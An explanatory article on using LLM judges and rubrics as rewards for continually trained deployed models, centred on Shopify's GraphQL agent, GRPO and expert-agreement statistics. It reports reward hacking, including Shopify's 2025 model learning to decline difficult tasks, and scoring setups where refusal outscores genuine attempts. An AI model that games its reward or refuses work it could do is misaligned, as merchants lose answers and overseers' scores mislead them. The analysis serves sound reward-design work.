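# LLM judges as reward signals in continual learning: how they are validated and where they fail

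## How a judge's scores come to train a deployed model

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores another model's output. A developer gives it a prompt containing a user's request, a response to that request and some criteria, and the judge returns a score or a pass/fail verdict, often with a written explanation. The method spread after the release of GPT-4 as a cheap substitute for human graders. Developers first used it mainly for evaluation, but more recently they have begun to use the scores to train the model being judged.

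Some companies now do this repeatedly on models that customers are already using. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually freeze these at release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) explains that praising a chatbot during a conversation does not change its weights, and that what looks like memory is a separate database of notes. Continual learning means repeatedly updating a deployed model's weights from what happens in use. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* uses much the same definition. The long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights to fit new material tends to overwrite what the model could do before.

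In *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises*, Denton (2026) describes a range of continual learning, from training on a single batch of recorded conversations, to training on daily batches, to updating the model between one request and the next. He puts many businesses at the single-batch end. The e-commerce company Shopify works in daily batches, and its system is the best-documented case of using a judge to train a deployed model.

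### Why open-ended tasks need a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what a good response is, so the model learns the wrong behavior if the reward is wrong.

For mathematics and code, a simple program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against a set of tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to such rewards, because a fixed rule is hard to exploit and developers can therefore train against it for a long time without the training going wrong.

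No such program can tell whether a reply to a shopkeeper was helpful. Comparing the reply with a reference answer doesn't work well either, since two good replies may have few words in common. The older solution was a reward model, a separate network trained on pairs of responses in which people had picked the better one. Wolfe points out that these pairs record which response people preferred but not why, and that a developer whose standards change has to collect new pairs.

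Rewards can also come from user behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on rewards derived from how users respond to the model's work, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. So continual learning does not strictly require a judge. But Jackson and colleagues call their training objective noisy and say it needs large batches, and Shopify had a similar problem with Flow, its tool for automating store tasks. Shopify found that how often merchants switched on the workflows its model wrote reflected the merchants' habits more than the model's quality, so the team optimised for a judge's score instead and kept the activation rate as a guardrail.

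What makes a judge usable as a reward is the rubric, the written list of criteria, with the meaning of each score, that experts and judge both apply. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace how rubrics moved from grading models to training them, largely because automatic checking stops where open-ended tasks begin. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give a common way of turning a rubric into a single number. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the total of all the positive weights. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and last, its reward is 7/10, or 0.7. (A criterion can also carry a negative weight, for things a response should not do.)

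The judge's score is a proxy reward, which training uses in place of the quality the developer wants. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly describes judges in this role as proxy reward models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this arrangement depends strongly on the quality of the verifier.

### From scores to updated weights

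Shopify's loop trains the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the usual technical word for the model in training.) GRPO compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same request, so nobody has to decide what counts as a good score in absolute terms.

The model first writes several responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Zhang and colleagues used eight. The judge then scores each one. For each response *i*, with score $r_i$, the algorithm computes an advantage:

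$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here mean(*r*) is the average score in the group and std(*r*) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a merchant asks which products are almost out of stock, and the model writes four responses. One finds the right products and lists them clearly, two find the right products but leave out the quantities, and one declines to answer. Their scores, shown below, have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

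| Response | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Quantities missing | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Quantities missing | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Declines | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.67 |

In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. The whole refusal therefore becomes less likely, and the advantage doesn't show where the response went wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also limits how far one update can shift the model's probabilities and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

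The formula has some consequences for what a judge needs to get right. If the judge is too generous to all four responses by the same amount, the error cancels out and the advantages stay as they are. If it gives all four the same score, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. (*OR Else* (2026) includes the small constant that implementations add to the denominator, so that the computer does not divide by zero.)

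If the scores in the table were instead 0.63, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.55, the advantages would be exactly the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gaps. Noise of a few hundredths in a judge's scores for equally good responses can therefore affect training about as much as a real difference in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a related bias in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose responses vary little. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, although doing so gives less weight to hard questions that the model only occasionally gets right.

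### Shopify's loop

Shopify's assistant for merchants, Sidekick, hands requests to specialised agents. One of them, the GraphQL agent, answers questions about a store by writing a GraphQL query, running it against the store's data and putting the result into plain words. It handles up to 2,000 requests a minute. In 2026 Shopify described how it replaced the general-purpose frontier model behind this agent with a smaller model that it retrains every day.

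Most of the preparation concerns the judge. Before anything is trained, Shopify's procedure has five steps, in this order:

1. **Rubric.** The product team writes down what good output is, under a few scored criteria: completeness, execution, response quality and safety.
2. **Expert agreement.** Two product experts independently label 25 randomly sampled conversations, and the team measures how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. Very low agreement means the rubric is ambiguous and needs rewriting. Otherwise the figure becomes the ceiling for the judge.
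3. **Calibration.** The team adjusts the judge's prompt until its labels match those of the experts.
4. **Backtest.** The team checks whether the judge would have picked the winners and losers of past A/B tests, experiments that showed two versions of the product to different users.
5. **Degradation tests.** Engineers make one behaviour worse on purpose and confirm that the matching score falls. If the agent stops trying to meet the user's goal, the goal-fulfilment score in particular should drop.

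Once the judge is in place, Shopify first improves the existing product without changing any model weights. A coding agent proposes a change to the prompts, the tool definitions or the surrounding code, and keeps it only if the judge's score goes up. Training starts once these gains level off.

The process starts with anonymised conversations that the judge scored low. A panel of frontier reasoning models criticises each one, and another model, the arbiter, merges the criticisms into a single repair instruction. The system inserts that instruction just before the user's turn, replays the conversation from there, and has the same judge score the new version. Replays that pass become training material, while those that fail again go to human experts at the data-labelling company Toloka, who correct them under the same rubric. Toloka says that some corrected conversations are also fed back to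 re-score the judge, and that its staff review conversations that merchants have marked with a thumbs-down.

The smaller model then learns in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the repaired conversations in full, including the reasoning behind each answer. In GRPO, the model writes its own groups of responses, the judge scores them, and the scores serve as the reward. An earlier Shopify GRPO system, from 2025, combined the judges' scores with rule-based syntax checks, but the 2026 account mentions only the calibrated judge.

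Every day, Shopify runs the repair pipeline, fine-tunes all of the model's weights on everything collected so far, and then repeats GRPO. It keeps the old conversations in the training data to protect against catastrophic forgetting. The same judge selects the failures, approves the repairs and supplies the reward, which is itself a risk.

Shopify claims that the resulting model is better than the frontier model and 96% cheaper to serve. It estimates that running this traffic for a year would cost about $27 million on a frontier model, based on average token costs, and closer to $1 million on its own model. These are serving costs, so they presumably leave out the daily training runs, the panel of frontier models and the human experts. The saving could still be very large with those included, but Shopify doesn't give the figures needed to calculate it.

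The quality claim is harder to assess because Shopify does not name the frontier model, give scores for either model, or say who or what compared them. The judge would have been the easiest way to compare them, but a higher score from it would be weak evidence that merchants were getting better answers, because GRPO trains the model directly to raise that score. A blind comparison by experts or an A/B test would be much stronger evidence, and Shopify may have run one. Shopify also does not report how many past A/B test results its judge matched, or how far the scores fell in the degradation tests. It has published a detailed procedure but little evidence of how well the checks worked.

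### Measuring, filtering and rewarding

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) mentions that a judge's label can become a monitoring signal, a filtering decision or a term in a reward. The same judge can serve all of these purposes, but its mistakes do more harm in some than in others.

Netflix, by comparison, uses judges to measure and filter text but not to reward the model. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes hundreds of thousands of short explanations a week of why a film or series might suit a viewer. Before anyone sees an explanation, three judges check it, each against a different required criterion. If it fails, the system adds the judge's reason to the prompt and the generating model tries again, up to three times. More than 75% of explanations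 pass within that limit, and Netflix drops the rest.

A wrong verdict in this system has a limited effect. Either a poor explanation reaches viewers, or the system revises or discards a good one. Netflix considers letting a poor explanation through the worse error and tunes its judges accordingly. Neither error changes the generating model's weights, so one mistake does not make the next more likely. Kong and colleagues list "promoting the judge from evaluator to reward model" among their future work. They suggest then turning the essential criteria into fixed constraints and letting training improve only the softer ones, because a single weighted score would settle the trade-off between them in advance.

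Shopify's Flow agent falls between the two arrangements. Each week a judge scores real conversations, and the high-scoring ones go into the training set while people review the rest. The judge's errors therefore affect the weights. But the model only imitates past conversations, including many in which the merchant then activated the workflow, so it has limited room to develop new ways of scoring well.

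GRPO removes that limit. The model generates fresh responses, and training makes those the judge scores above the group average more common, whether the high score reflects quality or a mistake by the judge. If a judge overrates one unusual kind of response that makes up 1% of a model's output, it is only slightly inaccurate as a measurement, but using its scores as a reward makes that kind of response more frequent with each round of training, until it may be a large share of the output. Something similar happened in Shopify's 2025 training runs, where the model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

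Rewarding demands the most of a judge because the responses it scores change during training. Experts label a sample of the current model's responses, and the judge's agreement with them is measured only on that sample. After further training, the model's responses may look quite different from any the experts saw. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, noted that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the newer policy. Its solution was to keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output, mixed with 10% of older data. A judge made of a prompt and a rubric isn't updated this way unless someone collects new labels and tunes it again. In a loop like Shopify's, the model it scores changes every day.

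## Writing the rubric that defines good output

A rubric turns product requirements, such as "answer the merchant's question from the right data", into criteria specific enough for two people to score the same way. For each of Shopify's four criteria (completeness, execution, response quality and safety), the product team writes anchors, short descriptions of what earns each score. The judge's first prompt contains the same anchors, so a vague anchor misleads both the experts and the judge.

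Shopify has not published its anchors, but the faults Toloka describes in Sidekick's work suggest what they need to cover. The agent might match a product by a similar title when its exact ID was available, use a fixed date where the merchant meant a relative one, or leave out part of a compound request. In each case the query runs and returns data, so a judge that scored only whether the query worked would give it full marks.

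Suppose a merchant asks for last month's sales of one product, split by location and payment type. Anchors for that kind of request might look like this (the wording is an illustration, not Shopify's):

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Declines a request the agent could have met, or misses most of it | Gives the sales but leaves out one of the two splits | Covers every part of the request |
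| Execution | The query fails or fetches the wrong data | The query finds the product by a similar title, although its ID was available | The query uses the right product, dates and filters |
| Response quality | The merchant can't tell what the figures mean | The figures are readable but the period is missing | The answer is plain and states the period |
| Safety | The agent changes store data without permission | (no middle score) | The agent changes nothing without permission |

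*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts working for the data company Surge AI write criteria for use as a reward. The experts first read several model responses and restate what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward beginner vocabulary lists, and training on it would produce more of them.

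Mehta and colleagues also advise against splitting criteria as finely as possible. If a rubric for the sales request had separate criteria for naming a month, giving a total and naming the right month, an answer that gave a total for the wrong month would meet two of the three. A single criterion that contains the correct total would fail that answer, and it also lets the judge check the total instead of working it out.

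Before using a criterion, its author grades a response by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. A criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration" failed this check because the judge counted the words "his heart" as alliteration. The author had to specify that alliteration meant repeating the stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

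### Scales, judges and prompts

The main choice for each criterion is between a graded scale and a yes/no check. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested both on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly 38–58% of the time but came within one step 85–93% of the time. The comparison is limited because a scale with more options offers more ways to miss, and a single yes/no criterion can't represent all of them.

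How much a one-step error matters depends on how the scores are used. Someone tracking average quality over thousands of conversations can mostly ignore such errors if they are in both directions. In GRPO, where the responses to one request are often similar, a one-step error can decide which of them training reinforces.

Yes/no checks have the opposite weakness. If a rubric has only one, all the responses in a group will often get the same mark, and the model learns nothing from that group. The usual solution is to use many checks. With 30, a response that meets 28 scores well above one that meets 15, though neither is perfect. A graded scale with good anchors can also work, but Shopify rejects judges prompted with something like "Rate this 0-10" without defining what a 6 means.

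A developer also has to decide whether one judge scores everything or each criterion gets its own. Shopify recommends small, focused judges, partly because it is easier to see whether the right score moves when one behaviour gets worse. Netflix divides the work among its judges in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch's software makes a separate call to the judge for every criterion by default, to stop a strong impression on one from affecting the others. (With three judges and ten criteria, that is 30 calls per response.)

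The evidence for separate calls is weaker than this consensus suggests. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared several methods on four sets of expert-graded material: student essays, biology answers, attempts to order DNA with an AI agent, and responses to harmful requests. Putting the whole rubric into one call worked best overall, and breaking it into weighted subcriteria did consistently worse. Wolfe reports a similar result from training in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where models did slightly better when the judge weighed all the criteria together and gave one score than when a formula added up separate verdicts.

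Dev and colleagues' result may not apply to a rubric like Shopify's. A language model, rather than an expert, split their rubrics into subcriteria, and the judges were older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers also measured only the error in the overall score. A team that needs to know which behaviour got worse has a reason to keep the scores separate even if the total becomes a little less accurate, but it should still test both approaches against its own experts' labels.

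Finally, a rubric can apply to every request or to just one. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and found that a fixed set of generic criteria did poorly compared with criteria written for each question. But a language model wrote the question-specific criteria using an expert's reference answer, and the results were noticeably worse without the reference.

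Nobody can write a reference answer for every request that Shopify's GraphQL agent handles. The four criteria for judging its output are general, but they cover only one agent doing one kind of work. Toloka describes separate judges and lists of typical faults for different Sidekick skills. Using general criteria within one kind of work seems a reasonable compromise when requests resemble one another. It would work less well for a general chatbot, because "complete" means something different for a poem than for a tax question.

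### Which conversations experts label, and why they explain their scores

Anchors need testing on real conversations. Many teams maintain a "golden set" of hand-picked cases, which can only contain problems that someone already thought of. Shopify therefore insists on including randomly sampled traffic, which shows how merchants actually phrase things and how the agent fails.

Random samples contain few examples of rare failures. If 4% of conversations involved an unauthorised change, a random sample of 25 would include one on average, with a 36% chance of including none. Kong and colleagues deal with this at Netflix by combining examples that experts wrote to show known faults, synthetic examples close to the line between pass and fail, and explanations sampled from the real system. They had about 900 examples when the online experiments began, and roughly 54% were failures. Failures are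 much rarer in the system's normal output, so a judge's results on this set measure how well it tells good explanations from bad ones, but not how often viewers would see a bad one.

Shopify also asks experts for the reasoning behind every score, and considers a score plus one sentence too little. Netflix requires a written reason for every fail. Unlike scores alone, these reasons show what to change in the judge's prompt when the judge disagrees with an expert. They can also reveal disagreements between experts who give the same score. Two experts might both give an answer 1 for completeness, one because a split is missing and the other because the dates are wrong. Wrong dates are a fault in execution, so the anchors need to specify which criterion covers them.

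### Turning the criteria into one reward

The weighted score described earlier gives points only for what a response does. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that also gives points for what it avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. A response earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and of each negative criterion it avoids. Dividing by the total of all the weights, ignoring their signs, keeps the reward between 0 and 1. (In Mahmoud and colleagues' own experiments every weight was positive.)

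A rubric might give a weight of 5 to a correct query, 3 to a complete answer, 1 to a clear answer and −4 to an unauthorised change. The absolute values of these weights add up to 13.

| Response | Points earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, complete and clear, no unauthorised change | 5 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 13 | 1.00 |
| Correct and clear but incomplete, no unauthorised change | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 | 0.77 |
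| Wrong query, clearly explained, no unauthorised change | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.38 |
| Refusal that meets no positive criterion | 4 | 0.31 |
| Wrong query, clearly explained, with an unauthorised change | 1 | 0.08 |

The refusal gets almost a third of the maximum score for doing no harm. It rightly scores higher than the failed attempt in the last row, since declining is better than altering a merchant's store without permission. But this scoring causes a problem when the model could learn to do the task but usually fails at first. If each attempt either succeeds completely or ends like the last row, refusing scores higher on average whenever the chance of success is below 25%. Training then reinforces refusals, and the model gets less practice at the task. Shopify's 2025 runs produced this kind of opting out, although the weights it used are not public.

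Removing the points for avoided harm helps if a developer uses a fixed pass mark, but by itself it makes no difference in GRPO. Rao and Callison-Burch divide by the positive weights only and subtract penalties, so the refusal scores 0/9. Mehta and colleagues' formula also penalises violations without rewarding their absence. Under either method, a refusal no longer starts a third of the way towards a fixed pass mark. For any one rubric, however, the scales with and without these points differ only by a constant shift and a constant factor. GRPO cancels both when it computes advantages, so the refusal still beats the harmful attempt by the same margin.

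Rao and Callison-Burch also raise negative scores to zero, so the harmful attempt's score rises from −3/9 to 0 and ties with the refusal. Training then no longer favours refusing or discourages the unauthorised change.

A better fix within the formula is a penalty for declining a request that the agent could have met. With a weight of −2, refusing scores better on average than trying only when the agent's success rate is below about 8%, down from 25%. A weight below −3 would make the harmful attempt score higher than the refusal. Within that limit, the right weight depends on how often the agent currently fails.

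Shopify's 2025 system used "gated rewards". Ordinary software first checks the syntax of the model's output and whether it fits the schema, the list of fields and values that the store's data allows. The judge's score counts only if the output passes. In the table, a query that could not run might still earn 0.38 for a clear explanation and for causing no harm, unless a gate sets the reward for failed output to zero.

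However, gates can make the refusal problem worse. A refusal contains no query to check. If it skips the gate and keeps its score of 0.31, it now scores higher than every broken query, including harmless ones. The gate has to reject refusals too, at least for requests the agent can meet, and someone has to decide which requests those are. Shopify doesn't explain how its gate handled refusals. A gate also can't catch a valid query that answers the wrong question, so the judge still has to check for that.

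Kong and colleagues suggest constraints for Netflix that would hold each must-have criterion at a set level while training improves the softer ones. Such constraints could also stop a model from earning reward by refusing requests. For the GraphQL agent, this might mean requiring correct queries at least 95% of the time and unauthorised changes no more than once in 10,000 requests, then improving completeness and clarity within those limits. A model that refused everything would make no unauthorised changes, but it would fail the requirement for correct queries.

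A limit is attractive because a product team can probably decide how many wrong queries to accept more easily than how many clear answers are worth one unauthorised change. But Netflix has not tried this in training. A limit on the overall rate also allows some individual violations, so an agent that can alter a store would still need permission checks in ordinary code.

### Evidence that better rubrics train better models

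Mehta and colleagues' ComplexConstraints is one of the more direct tests of expert-written rubrics as rewards. It has a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria and a separate training set of 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing, scheduling and similar office work. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria. One expert wrote the prompt and a reference response, the rubric was based on these, and a second expert reviewed the result.

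The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on about 900 of the training prompts. GPT-5 mini acted as the judge, and the reward was simply the fraction of criteria met. They then tested the model on the prompts they had held back and on two benchmarks from other teams:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back ComplexConstraints prompts (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
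| AdvancedIF (tasks passed) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge (tasks passed) | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the held-back prompts, the trained model met almost as many criteria as an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size, which met 73.9%. The gains on the outside benchmarks are better evidence that the model really improved, because other people wrote those criteria. MultiChallenge also tests long conversations, while the training prompts were all single requests.

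The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the experts, because it was a single training run and the researchers did not train a second model on machine-written rubrics for the same prompts. Mehta and colleagues cite another benchmark in which the same judge was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with machine-written ones, but that benchmark measured the accuracy of judging, not the results of training. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells expert-written data.

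In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair machine-written rubrics before training starts, for teams that can't afford an expert for each prompt. In their example of a defect, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor looks for gaps in a rubric by having one model write a response meant to earn full marks despite a serious fault. If the judge gives it full marks, a separate model checks that the fault is real and that it makes the response substantially worse. If so, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response then loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no change.

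Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score. Across nine test sets, RubricArmor's rubrics averaged 77.09%, against 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria per rubric hardly changed (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark), so the improvement came mostly from better criteria, not longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad responses.

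The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small models with GRPO on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, by varying margins. On a test that corrects for response length, the weakest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% using the next best rubrics. The strongest model's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, barely above the 42.2% it reached with a simpler checklist method. A language model judged all of these tests, so they don't establish that people would prefer the results. Mistakes by the model that confirms faults can also end up in the rubric.

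The same attack could be useful for a short expert-written rubric like Shopify's. The team would try to write a bad answer that scores full marks on all four criteria, and fix the anchors whenever they succeeded. Training searches for such answers anyway, and finding them beforehand takes less work.

### People revise their criteria as they grade

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift. This finding conflicts with the procedure so far, which assumes that a team can write the rubric first and apply it afterwards.

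Some participants added criteria when they met a kind of mistake they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a judge would have learned from those labels a standard the participant no longer held.

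Shankar and colleagues studied only nine people, who worked for up to 40 minutes, but they doubt that more time would have settled the participants' views. The criteria changed in response to particular outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different ones. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It raises the question of whether they were discovering what they really wanted or just fitting their criteria to the examples they saw.

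When a judge will supply a reward, it matters why its rubric was changed. Adding a criterion after seeing a new mistake makes the rubric better. Relaxing "all" to "most" because the model rarely manages "all" may be sensible if the original rule was too strict, but it may also lower the standard to what the model already does, in which case training would not reward the model for doing better. A written reason for each change would at least let someone else on the product team check which of these happened.

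Netflix and Toloka both plan to revise their labelling guidelines. Toloka numbers each version and updates the guidelines when a disagreement reveals a gap. In weekly reviews, Netflix found explanations that met every must-have criterion but were still confusing. It also found comparisons between stand-up specials that shared labels such as genre but came from very different cultural settings. When such a problem recurs, the experts rewrite the guidelines, which both the human raters and the judges use. Labels made before a rewrite may no longer be correct, so the affected conversations need regrading before anyone measures a judge against them.

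## How far experts agree, and what that lets a judge reach

Before a team can measure a judge against its experts, it needs to know how well the experts agree with one another. If two people who work on the product every day read the same anchors and score a conversation differently, their labels are a weak standard for testing a judge. Shopify uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure this agreement on its 25 double-labelled conversations.

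### Cohen's kappa on 25 conversations

The obvious measure is the share of conversations that get the same label from both experts, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two people who each passed 90% of conversations at random would agree 82% of the time without reading any of them. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

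Suppose two experts give 25 conversations a pass or a fail:

| | Expert B: pass | Expert B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: pass | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Expert A: fail | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 25 |

The two experts agree on 20 of the 25 conversations, so $P_o$ is 0.80. Expert A passes 60% of conversations and expert B passes 64%. By chance, both would pass a conversation 0.60 × 0.64 = 38.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.40 × 0.36 = 14.4% of the time, so $P_e$ is 0.528. Kappa is therefore 0.272/0.472, or 0.58. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses the conventional scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

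With only 25 conversations, the true figure could be quite different. A common approximation for the standard error is:

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n(1-P_e)^2}}$$

This comes to 0.17 in the example, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.91. To narrow it to plus or minus 0.1, the team would need about 276 conversations. (The approximation is itself rough for a sample as small as 25.)

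Shopify suspects that a rubric is ambiguous when kappa between experts is around 0.2, and it also uses kappa to set the ceiling for its judge. Twenty-five conversations are probably enough to check the rubric, because they can usually separate a workable one from a hopeless one, and a false alarm only means another meeting between the experts. They are far too few to set the ceiling, because a team can't do much with a target that lies somewhere between 0.24 and 0.91.

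### When failures are rare

Kappa also depends heavily on how many of the conversations are bad. Suppose the two experts again disagree on five conversations, split two and three as before, but both pass the other 20. They still agree 80% of the time, but because they now pass 88% and 92% of conversations, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa falls to about −0.11.

There is some sense in this result, because the experts never agreed on a single failure. But with so few fail labels, the sample says little about whether the rubric is clear. The same thing happens in larger samples. Suppose that each expert labels 90% of good conversations and 90% of bad conversations correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. Their kappa then depends on how many conversations are bad:

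| Share of conversations that are bad | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 4% | 82% | 0.21 |

The experts are equally accurate in every row. But when 4% of conversations are bad, Shopify's rule of thumb would have them rewrite a rubric that works as well as it does in the first row. This could easily happen with a criterion such as safety, because Shopify samples its traffic at random and safety violations are presumably rare.

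One remedy is to report agreement on passes and fails separately. Agreement on fails is twice the number of conversations that both experts failed, divided by the total number of fail labels they gave. Agreement on passes is calculated the same way. In the original example, agreement is 74% (14/19) on fails and 84% (26/31) on passes. In the example with no shared failures, it is 0% on fails and 89% on passes, which shows the problem much more clearly than a kappa of −0.11.

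Another remedy is to include more failures, as Netflix does in its labelled set. A kappa from such a set would be higher than one from random traffic with the same experts, so the two aren't comparable. Kong and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by replacing kappa with two figures: the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, which they call specificity, and the share of good ones that it passes. Neither figure changes just because bad explanations become rarer, although a sample with few failures gives only a rough estimate of specificity.

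### Graded scores and larger panels

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. That suits pass/fail labels but not a scale where 0 is further from 2 than from 1. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. With the usual quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance, so on a three-point scale a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step one.

For example, two experts might score 25 conversations from 0 to 2 and agree on 20 of them (ten 2s, five 1s and five 0s). If the other five are all disagreements between 1 and 2, ordinary kappa is 0.68 and weighted kappa is 0.84. If they are all disagreements between 0 and 2, ordinary kappa is the same but weighted kappa is only 0.47. Experts who split between 0 and 2 have a more serious problem with the anchors than experts who split between 1 and 2.

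Weighted kappa is therefore the better test of whether experts understand a graded scale the same way. But it may penalize one-step errors too lightly for a judge that supplies the reward for GRPO, where even those errors matter. A team that trains on graded scores should probably check both weighted and unweighted kappa.

Cohen's kappa also compares only two raters at a time. When several experts share the work and each labels only some of the conversations, Krippendorff's alpha fits better. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle any number of raters, as well as missing labels and ordered scales. The choice between the two often makes little difference. On their own data, with three raters for every item, Han and colleagues got 0.79 from both alpha and a weighted kappa for several raters.

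Correlation cannot replace these measures. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points lower than people on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. GRPO would cancel out this constant offset. But Shopify's judge also picks out failures and approves repairs, and a harsh judge would get many of those decisions wrong.

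### Is human agreement really the ceiling?

Shopify argues that experts sometimes disagree because some conversations are ambiguous, so the goal is a judge that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. In its 2025 account, Shopify called human agreement the "theoretical maximum" for its judges. Repeated changes to the prompts raised the judges' kappa with people from 0.02 to 0.61, close to the 0.69 between experts.

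The rate at which experts agree with each other is a reasonable practical target for a judge, but a judge could exceed it. Experts disagree partly because conversations are ambiguous and partly because experts make mistakes, and a judge doesn't have to make the same mistakes.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Assume that half of the conversations are good and half are bad, that every one has a correct label, and that each expert gives that label with probability *q*. Assume also that mistakes are independent and equally likely on good and bad conversations. Chance agreement is then 0.5, so kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

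$$\kappa_{\text{experts}} = 2\left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right] - 1 = (2q-1)^2$$

A perfect judge agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which happens with probability *q*:

$$\kappa_{\text{perfect judge}} = 2q - 1 = \sqrt{\kappa_{\text{experts}}}$$

If each expert is right 90% of the time, the figures are:

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 82% | 0.64 |
| Perfect judge and one expert | 90% | 0.80 |
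| Perfect judge and the majority of three experts | 97.2% | 0.94 |

So the highest kappa a judge can reach against a single expert is the square root of the kappa between experts. The limit is higher against a majority vote, because the other experts usually outvote one expert's mistake. With Shopify's kappa of 0.69 between experts, the limit would be about 0.83 against one expert and 0.96 against the majority of three.

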